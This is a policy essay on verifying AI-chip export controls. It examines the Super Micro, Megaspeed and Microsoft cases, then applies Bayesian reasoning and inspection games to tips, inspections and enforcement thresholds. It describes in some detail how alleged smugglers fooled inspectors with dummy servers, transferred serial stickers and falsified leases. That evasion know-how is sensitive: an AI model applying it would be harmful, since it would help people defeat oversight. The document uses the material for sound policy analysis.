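Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged one of its founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a contractor they described as a fixer, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors allege that from about 2024 the three arranged to sell at least $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the end user. The defendants and the company's executives then allegedly had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including more than $510 million worth in about three weeks in April and May 2025.

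Super Micro's own compliance staff had been suspicious. As the buyer's orders grew, they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor, managing the auditors' access, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

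The audits therefore verified very little. Thousands of replica servers allegedly stood in the warehouse where the buyer was supposed to keep the real ones. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and reattach them. If the stickers came from real servers, an inspector who compared them with the shipping records would have found a match, and checking a larger sample would not have helped. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would probably have exposed the replicas, because they didn't work. A cryptographic test like the one in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would be even harder to fool, because a replica has no chip to produce the response.

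An earlier inquiry had also found nothing wrong. After Ernst & Young resigned as Super Micro's auditor in October 2024, a new board member examined eleven export transactions that Ernst & Young had noted. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*). She may have been right about those eleven, but the alleged scheme was running during part of 2024, so her findings revealed little about the company's other exports.

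Prosecutors cite evidence from other sources. They say surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another man unpacking dummies and changing the labels, and that the defendants discussed quantities and delivery points in China on encrypted messaging apps. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) does not report who owned the cameras or what first alerted investigators.

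That gap makes the December check hard to judge. If agents already had the footage when the Commerce officer arrived, the visit may have served mainly to record what the suspects would claim. If they got it later, the dummies may well have fooled the officer. Prosecutors obtained the indictment only about three months after the check, which suggests they already had other evidence, but this is a guess.

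Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* in The Indian Express. Prosecutors had accused him of staging the dummies and lying to the Commerce officer during the inspection. His plea is the strongest evidence in any of the diversion cases, since he admitted to crimes that could send him to prison. But he made an agreement with prosecutors, and his plea doesn't prove anyone else's guilt.

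Liaw has pleaded not guilty and still denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was planned for November 2026, but the court reportedly moved it to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*) after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the defendants deceived it. In August the company said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

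### What inspectors saw at Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that used to be a Chinese gaming business. Tom's Hardware reports that it quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia and secured as much as $2 billion of chips. It bought them through Aivres, a US subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, rather than directly from Nvidia.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) credits "proactive monitoring" for the lead, without explaining what the departments monitored. Reporters for The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* later added information by visiting sites in four countries, reading shipping records and interviewing more than 30 people.

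Officials suspected Megaspeed of two things, which call for different checks. It might have sent chips on to China, which would be illegal without a licence. It might also have kept the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented them to customers in China, which the Times described as "not necessarily illegal". Counting chips in a data centre helps only to check for smuggling.

BIS inspected a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024, and what officials found there increased their concern, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and said that all the chips were accounted for, Thairath Online reports. Nvidia also said that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

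Bloomberg, however, found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw on its visits, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Both accounts may be accurate. If Nvidia checked the chips at certain sites against a list for those sites, every chip on the list could have been there while others were elsewhere. The accounts conflict only if Nvidia's list covered everything Megaspeed had imported. Bloomberg found no clear proof of illegal transfers to China.

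It also noticed a gap between Megaspeed's declared data-centre capacity and the hardware it had imported. As a rough example, a server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a company that imports 20,000 of these chips needs 25 megawatts to run them all. If its data centres can supply only 10 megawatts, at least 12,000 chips must be idle or somewhere else, perhaps in storage or at another company's site. That result would justify asking where they are, and the comparison uses records that nobody at the inspected site controls. The false leases in the Super Micro case would have helped to defeat such a check.

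On 24 June 2025 BIS agents carried out another check, in Singapore, and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The US departments have not published the result. They call the visit an "enforcement action", while Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a "voluntary" check after shipment. Both descriptions are partly accurate, since the agents were inspecting a buyer and questioning a suspect. If they went only to the company's Singapore office, they could have read records but probably not counted many chips, because the servers under investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia.

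Singapore's police had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 but learned of the US interest only on the day of the check. They wanted to know whether servers had left Malaysia for another country, contrary to what companies had declared. The ministry explains that police "could not rely solely on declarations" and needed records from abroad. They asked Super Micro, as a supplier, and then repeatedly asked the US authorities for help in getting its cooperation, but received little. In February 2026 they concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company during the investigation, and barred her from returning.

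Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce had asked for records of direct and indirect sales. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the Singapore check. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, according to Gulf News' *Commerce Department adds Singapore firm and six others to entity list*. BIS will review licence applications with a presumption of denial, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* reports.

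Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls and local laws. The listing doesn't directly contradict this, because BIS can list a company for a "significant risk" without proving a violation.

That low standard makes the 17-month wait hard to explain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted the company listed for months but that "Commerce has the pen", according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national security warnings. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. Commerce has defended its investigation but has not said why it waited.

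Investigators sometimes avoid a public listing so they don't warn a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025. A political explanation is also possible. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, and that the administration had held off on listing more than 100 other companies to avoid a dispute with Beijing. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department. Neither explanation is established.

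The delay mattered more if Megaspeed could still get chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told RedState, a conservative site, that the company had kept buying after Nvidia's ban, and asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. Megaspeed could have bought from other sellers, since the ban bound only Nvidia and Megaspeed had bought through another company before. But McGuire's statement is the only public basis for the claim that purchases continued, so it needs confirmation.

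US officials also suspect that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators had reached no conclusion, and China calls the accusation groundless. BIS listed Megaspeed about two weeks after the suspicion became public, so the suspicion may have influenced the decision. Commerce could reasonably have thought that an intelligence link increased the risk of diversion, but it may simply have been responding to the criticism.

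Neither US department had announced charges against Megaspeed when they issued their joint statement on 17 November 2026. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft, a compute provider, enforced its own terms against a customer in a case that did not involve smuggled chips. This is close to what Heim and colleagues had in mind, except that the information came first from journalists.

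On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources told them the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes. Microsoft had said in May that internal and external reviews had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief following reports that Azure quietly powered military*.

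Microsoft started a new review after the August article. It examined its own business records and did not look at what the Israeli defence ministry had stored. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* recounts that in September the company reported evidence for "elements" of the article, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

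Microsoft could use these records to confirm that a large store of data existed and where it was, but not that it contained phone calls or what anyone did with them. On those questions, it still had only the press reports and whatever the customer told it. Heim and colleagues accept this limit when they reject routine inspection of customers' data.

Microsoft nevertheless disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit within the ministry before its review was finished. It did not close the ministry's whole account. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". Protesters, including employees, had been pressing the company for months to go much further, so the new evidence may not have been its only reason for acting.

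The cut-off may also have come too late to affect the recordings. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the August article. A customer that loses one provider may find another, and the Guardian's sources said that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services.

The restriction may also have made some evidence harder to check. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that a defendant in a US terrorism case asked a court in October 2026 to stop the authentication of six recordings, and that the restriction on Israeli agencies' cloud access is complicating the prosecution. This needs better confirmation. More generally, if a provider closes an account without preserving its contents, investigators may lose records they need later.

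Microsoft has since closed its review, for which it used the law firm Covington & Burling. The final findings match those of September 2025 and again rest only on business records, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft announced stricter reviews before it signs contracts with security agencies. It also announced a channel for anonymous reports, which lets staff raise concerns inside the company before they go to a newspaper.

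The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had also investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. If it hadn't been, that might help explain why the earlier reviews found nothing, but the summary of the final review doesn't address this. The subsidiary's head left in 2026.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Outside information | What checks had established | Action | Position in late November 2026 |
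|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Anonymous tip | Servers went to Malaysia; final destination unknown | Raids and fraud charges | Five people and six companies face charges; no verdict |
| Super Micro | Surveillance video and encrypted messages; first lead unknown | Company audits apparently accepted dummy servers | Arrests and indictment | One guilty plea; the co-founder denies the charges; one defendant is a fugitive |
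| Megaspeed | Commerce's monitoring, later press investigations | Nvidia reported all chips present; results of the June 2025 US check unpublished | Nvidia's "no sell" list, then the Entity List | No US charges announced; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Microsoft | Press reports based on leaks and interviews | Storage and use of AI services, but not the content | Some services disabled for one unit | Review closed and policies tightened |

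Singapore's police, BIS in the Megaspeed case, and Microsoft all acted while the central fact was still unverified. The police didn't know where the servers had gone, BIS cited a risk, and Microsoft hadn't seen the recordings. Each chose a measure it could justify with what it did know. A fraud charge required evidence of a lie, and Microsoft needed only enough evidence to conclude that a customer was breaking its terms.

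The strength of the evidence doesn't explain the timing well. Singapore brought criminal charges in the same month it opened its investigation, while BIS took about two years to list Megaspeed, even though a listing required much weaker evidence than a conviction. Microsoft acted the month after the article appeared. The willingness of the organisation that could act seems to have mattered more, and public pressure preceded both Microsoft's decision and the Megaspeed listing.

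These cases are a poor guide to how often tips are right or inspections work. A tip usually becomes public when it leads to charges. If police receive ten tips and drop nine, newspapers may report only the one that looked sound, which makes tips look more reliable than they are. Inspections look less reliable than they are, because a warehouse of dummy servers makes the news and a visit that finds every chip in place does not. The US government counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but nobody can count the diversions that went undetected.

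The three diversion cases also overlap. Singapore opened its investigation of Megaspeed in the same month as the raids. Super Micro supplied servers in the Aperia case and held records that police wanted for the Megaspeed investigation. Weak controls at one supplier or along one trade route might partly explain all three cases, so they shouldn't count as three independent tests of the same idea.

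Most of the claims are also still untested. Sun's guilty plea is the only admission of a crime in the four cases. An indictment contains what prosecutors believe they can prove, and a listing states an official judgement of risk, often without the evidence for it. Nvidia and Microsoft were reporting on their own customers, and Super Micro on its own managers. Defence lawyers should be able to question the evidence about the dummy servers, including how investigators obtained it, at Liaw's trial, but Megaspeed has no upcoming trial where the claims about it could be tested.

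## How should intelligence and verified data be combined?

BIS suspected that Megaspeed was diverting chips, while Nvidia reported that its inspectors had found every chip in place. An official in that position should use both pieces of evidence rather than trust only the source that seems more reliable. The official can estimate how much each piece changes the probability that the company is breaking the rules, then decide whether that probability is high enough for the measure under consideration. The numbers needed for this calculation are hard to find, though the arithmetic is easy.

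### How checks and action affect each other

Intelligence is most useful for choosing whom to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies start with the people and organisations most likely to attempt forbidden research, then search financial data for signs such as chip rentals or hiring. The paper adds that open sources may be enough to find rule-breakers who don't hide their work. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature for its nuclear checks.

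A lead can be fairly weak if it is only used to choose what to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI catalogued large AI data centres. Epoch picked candidates from public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. A wrong candidate wasted some of Epoch's time but did not harm the building's owner.

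Insiders can help inspectors decide what to check without accusing anyone. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, an employee who is unaware of any violation may still know something that contradicts the company's declarations. For example, a technician might mention that a hall the company declared empty has been drawing full power since March. An inspector can then visit the hall to see whether it is in use.

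The check may confirm the suspicion, weaken it or leave it unresolved. Heim and colleagues outline a procedure for cloud providers in which a customer declares what a large job is for and a classifier tests the declaration. If the result is inconclusive, the provider investigates further before anyone considers a penalty.

Enforcement also creates new things to verify. Suppose the regulator settles with Tarnbrook over an unreported training run, on condition that Tarnbrook accepts quarterly audits for three years. Someone then has to carry out the audits, and missing one would be a new violation. Verification can also end a restriction. FinIntegrity reports that BIS removed a Chinese and a Saudi company from the Unverified List in October 2024 after establishing that they were legitimate.

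Finally, intelligence can reveal that the checks don't work. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, governments' own intelligence would "supplement and validate" the inspectors' monitoring. If informants keep reporting diversion at sites that have passed inspection, either the informants are unreliable or the inspectors are looking at dummies, as the Commerce officer allegedly was in the Super Micro case.

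### Why a flag should not trigger a penalty

The figures in this example and the ones that follow are invented. A regulator oversees 10,000 customers, of whom 10 are violating a rule. An automatic detector catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 9 violators and about 100 compliant customers, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If each flag automatically closed an account, about 100 compliant customers would lose their accounts along with the 9 violators.

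As in the earlier example with 1,000 jobs, most flags are wrong because violators are rare. A flag still raises the chance that a customer is violating the rule from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent.

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If it also has the same error rates, it will confirm about eight of the nine violators and only one of the 100 compliant customers. If it makes the same mistakes as the detector, it may confirm nearly all 100. Running the same classifier again on the same kind of job is therefore a poor second check, and asking the customer for its project records is a better one.

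Intelligence helps by narrowing which customers the detector checks. Suppose leads narrow the 10,000 customers to 100, including five of the violators. The detector would then flag four or five violators and about one compliant customer, so more than four in five flags would be correct. But a regulator that checked only those 100 customers would never find the other five violators or learn that its list was incomplete.

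### What a tip and an inspection are worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. It needs a starting estimate, called the prior, and a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the suspicion were true than if it were false. The rule is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a chip buyer has a 5 percent prior chance of diverting its chips, because about one in twenty similar buyers does so. The odds of diversion are then 1 to 19. The regulator next receives a kind of tip that is 30 times more likely to arrive if the buyer is diverting than if it isn't.

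- Odds after the tip: (1 ÷ 19) × 30 ≈ 1.58.
- Probability: 1.58 ÷ (1 + 1.58) ≈ 61 percent.

A tip with a likelihood ratio of 30 to 1 would make diversion 97 percent likely only if half of all buyers were diverting chips.

The regulator now inspects the buyer, and the buyer passes. Honest buyers pass this inspection 95 percent of the time and fail the rest because of lost paperwork or a server away for repair. How strongly a pass suggests that the buyer is honest depends on how often diverters also pass.

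- If diverters pass 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21. The odds fall to 0.33, and the probability to 25 percent.
- If diverters pass 80 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84. The odds fall only to 1.33, and the probability to 57 percent.

The strict inspection removes much of the suspicion, while the lenient one hardly changes it, although both might be recorded only as a pass. Nikakhtar, a former US official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's commerce ministry routinely "constrained" American end-use checks, sometimes allowing only half a day. Such a visit might be long enough to count the servers in one room but probably not to test them. Inspectors should therefore record what they could not examine as well as the result, so that whoever weighs the pass against a tip can judge how easily a diverter would have passed.

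### When the estimate is high enough to act

A 25 percent chance of diversion may be enough to justify one measure but far too low to justify another. The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the buyer is diverting, *W* the harm from acting against an honest buyer, and *N* the harm from not acting against a diverter.

- Expected cost of acting: (1 − *p*) × *W*.
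- Expected cost of not acting: *p* × *N*.
- Acting is cheaper when *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *N*).

Suppose leaving a diverter alone does 9 units of harm. A short hold on the buyer's next shipment does 1 unit of harm to an honest buyer, so a hold is justified when the probability that the buyer is a diverter exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. A permanent cut-off does 15 units of harm to an honest buyer, so its threshold is 15 ÷ (15 + 9), or 62.5 percent.

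After the tip alone, the regulator should hold the shipment and inspect it, but the probability of 61 percent is just short of the threshold for a permanent cut-off. The regulator should do the same after the lenient inspection. Even after the strict inspection, the remaining 25 percent justifies a short hold, because the example assumes that the hold costs an honest buyer little. A hold long enough to cost an honest buyer more than about 3 would need a probability above 25 percent, so after the buyer passes the strict inspection, the regulator should finish its inquiries quickly or release the shipment.

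The formula also assumes that no harm occurs when the decision is correct. *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026), which is about detecting hidden radio signals, sets out the general version without this assumption. That version replaces *N* with the harm that acting would prevent. If most of the buyer's chips have already left the country, a cut-off might prevent only 5 of the 9 units of harm. The threshold for a permanent cut-off then rises to 15 ÷ (15 + 5), or 75 percent. Regulators should therefore be more willing to act before a shipment leaves than afterward, even when the evidence is the same.

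Someone has to assign numbers to the harm from each kind of error, and the regulator doesn't bear all of that harm. An official who is blamed for missed smugglers but never hears from a bankrupt cloud company may rate the harm of a wrong cut-off at 5 instead of 15. That lowers the threshold from 62.5 to about 36 percent. The law limits this by setting standards of proof that apply regardless of the official's estimates.

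### What should follow each result

A check can end without a pass or a failure, for example when a buyer refuses an inspection. The table starts from the 61 percent estimate reached after the tip. A diverter is assumed to be four times as likely as an honest buyer to refuse.

| Result of the check | Likelihood ratio | Chance of diversion afterwards | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, strict inspection | 0.21 | 25% | Keep any hold short; re-examine the tip |
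| Passed, lenient inspection | 0.84 | 57% | Keep the hold; carry out a better inspection |
| Failed, strict inspection | 16 | 96% | Hear the buyer's explanation, then consider a cut-off |
| Refused by the buyer | 4 | 86% | Offer another kind of check, then treat further refusal as serious |
| Impossible for every buyer | 1 | 61% | Keep the hold and look for other evidence |

If the chips pass inspection, the regulator should go back to the informant, because what the pass shows depends on what the informant claimed. If the informant said that the chips had left a particular warehouse and the inspectors tested all of them there, the tip was false, and the hold should end. If the informant said that the buyer was renting the chips to a listed firm, the inspection didn't test that claim, so the pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for it, however strict the inspection was.

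If a buyer fails a strict inspection after a tip, the chance of diversion rises to 96 percent. Without the tip, the same failure would raise it from the 5 percent prior to only 46 percent, which is below the threshold for a permanent cut-off. Even so, one honest buyer in twenty fails, so the regulator should first ask whether the missing server is at a repair shop and check the answer.

If a company refuses an inspection and says it has to protect its customers' data, the regulator can offer another method, such as an outside auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. A company that rejects every method has fewer innocent explanations left. Refusals are less informative when the inspection is lenient, because a diverter who expects to pass has no reason to refuse.

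If a government blocks all visits, honest buyers and diverters are equally likely to go unchecked, so a blocked visit doesn't help distinguish between them. Blocking visits to only a few companies is more suspicious, because the government may be protecting them.

BIS (2002) wrote that its inability to complete a check "raises questions" about a buyer, and it published the Unverified List so that exporters would treat such buyers as a red flag. JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* notes that many Chinese companies blamed their government's policies for the failed checks, but the October 2022 policy tightens restrictions whoever was responsible.

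If those companies were right, the failed checks were not evidence against them. The restrictions may still be useful as pressure on Beijing, but officials should keep that purpose separate from evidence about a particular company. Otherwise, someone who later reads a company's file may mistake a blocked visit for grounds for suspicion.

### Second sources and repeated ones

After the lenient inspection, the probability that the buyer is guilty is 57 percent, just below the threshold for a permanent cut-off. A second source then reports diversion. If this source is independent, and such a report is three times as likely if the buyer is guilty as if it is innocent, the odds of guilt rise from 1.33 to 3.99 and the probability rises to 80 percent. The regulator could then justify a permanent cut-off under the assumed costs.

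If the second source merely repeats the first, its report would have arrived whether or not the buyer was guilty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 57 percent. Repetition is easy to miss when a tip is passed on several times. An informant may speak to the police and to a journalist, a foreign agency may read the journalist's article, and a customs officer may pass on the agency's warning. If an official counted the article, the warning and the customs report as three new sources, each three times likelier if the buyer was guilty, the estimate would rise to 97 percent, even though all three repeat what the same informant said.

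To guard against this, the official can trace each report to the person or record it came from, and ask whether the report would exist if the first informant had kept quiet. This is harder when agencies share a conclusion but withhold its source, as they often do. The agency could at least say whether two reports share a source, without naming it.

Many sources are only partly independent. Two employees may each have seen something suspicious and then compared notes. The second account deserves some weight, but less than a fully independent one. In this example, a likelihood ratio of just 1.25 would lift the estimate from 57 percent to the 62.5 percent needed for a cut-off. Slightly misjudging how much the two accounts overlap could therefore decide the case, so it is worth looking for a different type of evidence before doing anything permanent.

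Technical sources can also share errors. A provider's usage report and a regulator's classifier may both rely on the same chip readings, so a forged reading would make both wrong. Import records and the capacity of a site's power supply come from separate organisations and are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) applies this idea to data centres hidden on the seabed. No single method would reliably reveal one, but inspectors could monitor the few manufacturers of large pressure vessels, follow the ships that lay power cables and place underwater microphones. A builder who deceived the inspectors monitoring the manufacturers would still need a power cable, so following the ships could still reveal the site.

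Accusers may influence one another even without sharing information. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) model a possible offender and several potential victims who decide whether to report. When the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the crime, each person's decision depends heavily on whether they expect the others to report. Their reports then become less and less informative about the crime, and crime becomes common. One remedy they propose is a smaller punishment.

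Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find a similar problem when a court adds up accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one unspecified offence. Both results are theoretical, and employees reporting a chip company differ from victims reporting an abuser, so the results don't show that joint accusations against a chip company would be worthless. They do suggest caution about, for example, a rule that closes an account after three complaints, because an employee who has already heard of two would know that a third would close it.

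### Disputed starting points

The 5 percent prior was an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose a trade ministry thinks 1 percent of such buyers divert chips and a security agency thinks 20 percent do, but both accept the same likelihood ratios for the tip and the inspections.

| Prior | After the tip | After the tip and a strict pass | After the tip and a lenient pass |
|---|---|---|---|
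| 1% | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| 5% | 61% | 25% | 57% |
| 20% | 88% | 61% | 86% |

The agency and the ministry should both support a short hold after the tip, because even 23 percent is above the 10 percent threshold. Only the agency would want an immediate permanent cut-off. After a strict pass, the agency's estimate would fall below the threshold for a cut-off, but the ministry would then want to end even the hold.

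Calculating with several priors like this is more useful than arguing about which is correct. Officials can take a measure that makes sense across the whole range without settling the dispute, but they need more evidence for one that makes sense only at the highest prior. The ministry, which puts the probability of guilt at 6 percent after a strict pass, would need evidence about 26 times more likely under guilt than under innocence before it could accept a permanent cut-off.

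Better data would narrow the range, but there isn't much. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. One analyst could therefore assume that secret data centres hold 300,000 chips and another that they hold 3 million, a tenfold difference before either has examined any suspicious buildings.

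The prior also depends on the comparison group. A new reseller in Malaysia might have a prior of 5 percent when compared with all foreign buyers and 20 percent when compared with other new resellers in Malaysia. The narrower group is usually better if it contains enough known cases. But an official who raises the prior because the buyer uses a high-risk address should not count the address again as evidence.

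The likelihood ratio of the tip is just as uncertain. If rewards for informants brought in more false tips and the ratio fell from 30 to 15, the tip would raise the probability from 5 percent to 44 percent instead of 61 percent. A regulator could estimate the ratio by recording how its tips turn out, including those it dropped, and by inspecting a sample of buyers about whom it had received no tips.

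### Customers who adapt

Applying Bayes' rule assumes that the buyer's guilt or innocence is already settled. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, point out that an inspected company's guilt is a "strategic choice". A company may decide whether to cheat based on how likely it is to be caught, so a prior drawn from last year's cases may be wrong once the regulator changes its methods.

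Inspection games are mathematical models in which one side wants to violate rules secretly and the other plans inspections. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces them to work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms-reduction treaties. Later researchers applied the models to tax, accounting and other fields.

A simple version shows where a 5 percent prior might come from. An inspection costs the regulator $50,000 and always detects diversion. Catching a diverter is worth $1 million to the regulator, so inspecting pays only if more than 5 percent of buyers are diverting. A buyer gains $2 million from successful diversion and loses $8 million if caught, so diverting pays only if the chance of inspection is below 20 percent. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is that 5 percent of buyers divert chips and the regulator inspects 20 percent of all buyers. If more buyers diverted, the regulator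 would inspect everyone and diversion would stop, but if fewer did, inspections would stop and diversion would return.

If the loss from being caught rises to $18 million, the regulator needs to inspect only 10 percent of buyers to make diversion unprofitable, but the diversion rate stays at 5 percent because it depends on the regulator's costs. In theory, then, a harsher penalty reduces inspections but not violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. Cheaper inspections would reduce diversion even in theory. At $20,000 each, the equilibrium diversion rate would fall to 2 percent.

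The timing of inspections also matters. Suppose a regulator can make only one inspection in two months. The buyer sees whether the inspector has already come, gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always comes in the second month, the buyer will violate in the first. So the regulator has to choose the month at random, with probability *x* of inspecting in the first.

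- Violating in the first month gives the buyer an expected (1 − *x*) − *x*, or 1 − 2*x*.
- Waiting gives the buyer *x*, because the second month is safe only if the inspector has already been.
- The two are equal when *x* = 1/3.

At one third, the buyer gains nothing by choosing one month over the other. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the problem for any number of periods and inspections. With two inspections in twelve months and the same payoffs, its formula gives a 15 percent chance of an inspection in the first month. The best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspector has already missed, which is useful because a real inspector wouldn't know that number.

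The regulator can do better by announcing its strategy in advance, which the literature calls inspector leadership. It announces the probabilities of inspection but keeps the dates secret. In von Stengel's model, a buyer who believes the announcement obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reach a similar conclusion for inspections that can produce false alarms, under what they consider reasonable assumptions. But once the buyer knows the last inspection is over, it can violate the rules freely, so the regulator should avoid revealing how many inspections it can make.

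Such a promise is hard to keep, because if the announcement works, inspectors will find nothing year after year and the regulator will be tempted to spend the money elsewhere. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites research showing that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore the commitment, though the supervisor may collude with the company it watches. This is another argument for separate institutions, provided that someone also oversees the supervisor.

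Rothenstein and Zamir add measurement errors. In their model, the inspector makes one secret visit at a random time, and the company wants a violation to go undetected for as long as possible. A final, perfect inspection ends the period. If the secret visit is also perfect, a violation lasts on average 37 percent of the period. Their formula gives 45 percent with the error rates of the strict inspection in the earlier example, and 82 percent with those of the lenient one. Weak inspections therefore give the regulator less information and also give diverters more time. False alarms are a separate problem because they reveal that the inspector has already visited, so a company that was waiting can then violate at once.

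The model was designed for pollution and includes no fine, so these percentages are not forecasts for chip smuggling. Inspection games in general also assume that both sides know each other's costs and gains, but a regulator facing a shell company does not know the company's. The advice to randomise depends much less on exact figures than the recommended rates do.

Companies can also adapt by manipulating the data, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats as a central part of the subject. When violators learn to disguise their work, a clean reading becomes weaker evidence of compliance, even though the detector hasn't changed. If the detector with 10,000 customers caught 45 percent of violators instead of 90, it would still flag about 100 compliant customers but only four or five violators. The regulator would see almost as many flags as before and might not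 notice that the detector was missing more violators.

Offenders can also adapt by intimidating informants. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* models a regulator that relies on a potential whistleblower whom the offender can threaten with retaliation. If the regulator intervenes whenever it receives a report, the offender can infer from an intervention that somebody talked, which makes the threat effective. A regulator that responds too readily therefore stops hearing from informants. If only four people at Tarnbrook knew about the listed firm and inspectors arrive the morning after one of them calls, Tarnbrook has only four people to suspect.

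Random inspections give informants some cover, because a visit no longer implies a tip. The regulator can also delay its response to some tips, although it risks losing the chips in the meantime. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors interview every employee for the same length of time, so that nobody can identify the whistleblower by how long their interview lasted.

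## What protects a customer when the evidence is secret or wrong?

Hiding an informant's identity often means keeping the accusation vague. If a customer learns only that an agency "has concerns", it can't show that an invoice is forged or that the informant holds a grudge. Its protection must then come from limits on what the agency and the cloud provider may do, or from a judge who can examine the evidence on the customer's behalf.

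### Orders, warnings and requests

Suppose an agency tells Tarnbrook's provider that Tarnbrook is dangerous. The provider should find out whether this is a binding order, a formal warning or an informal request.

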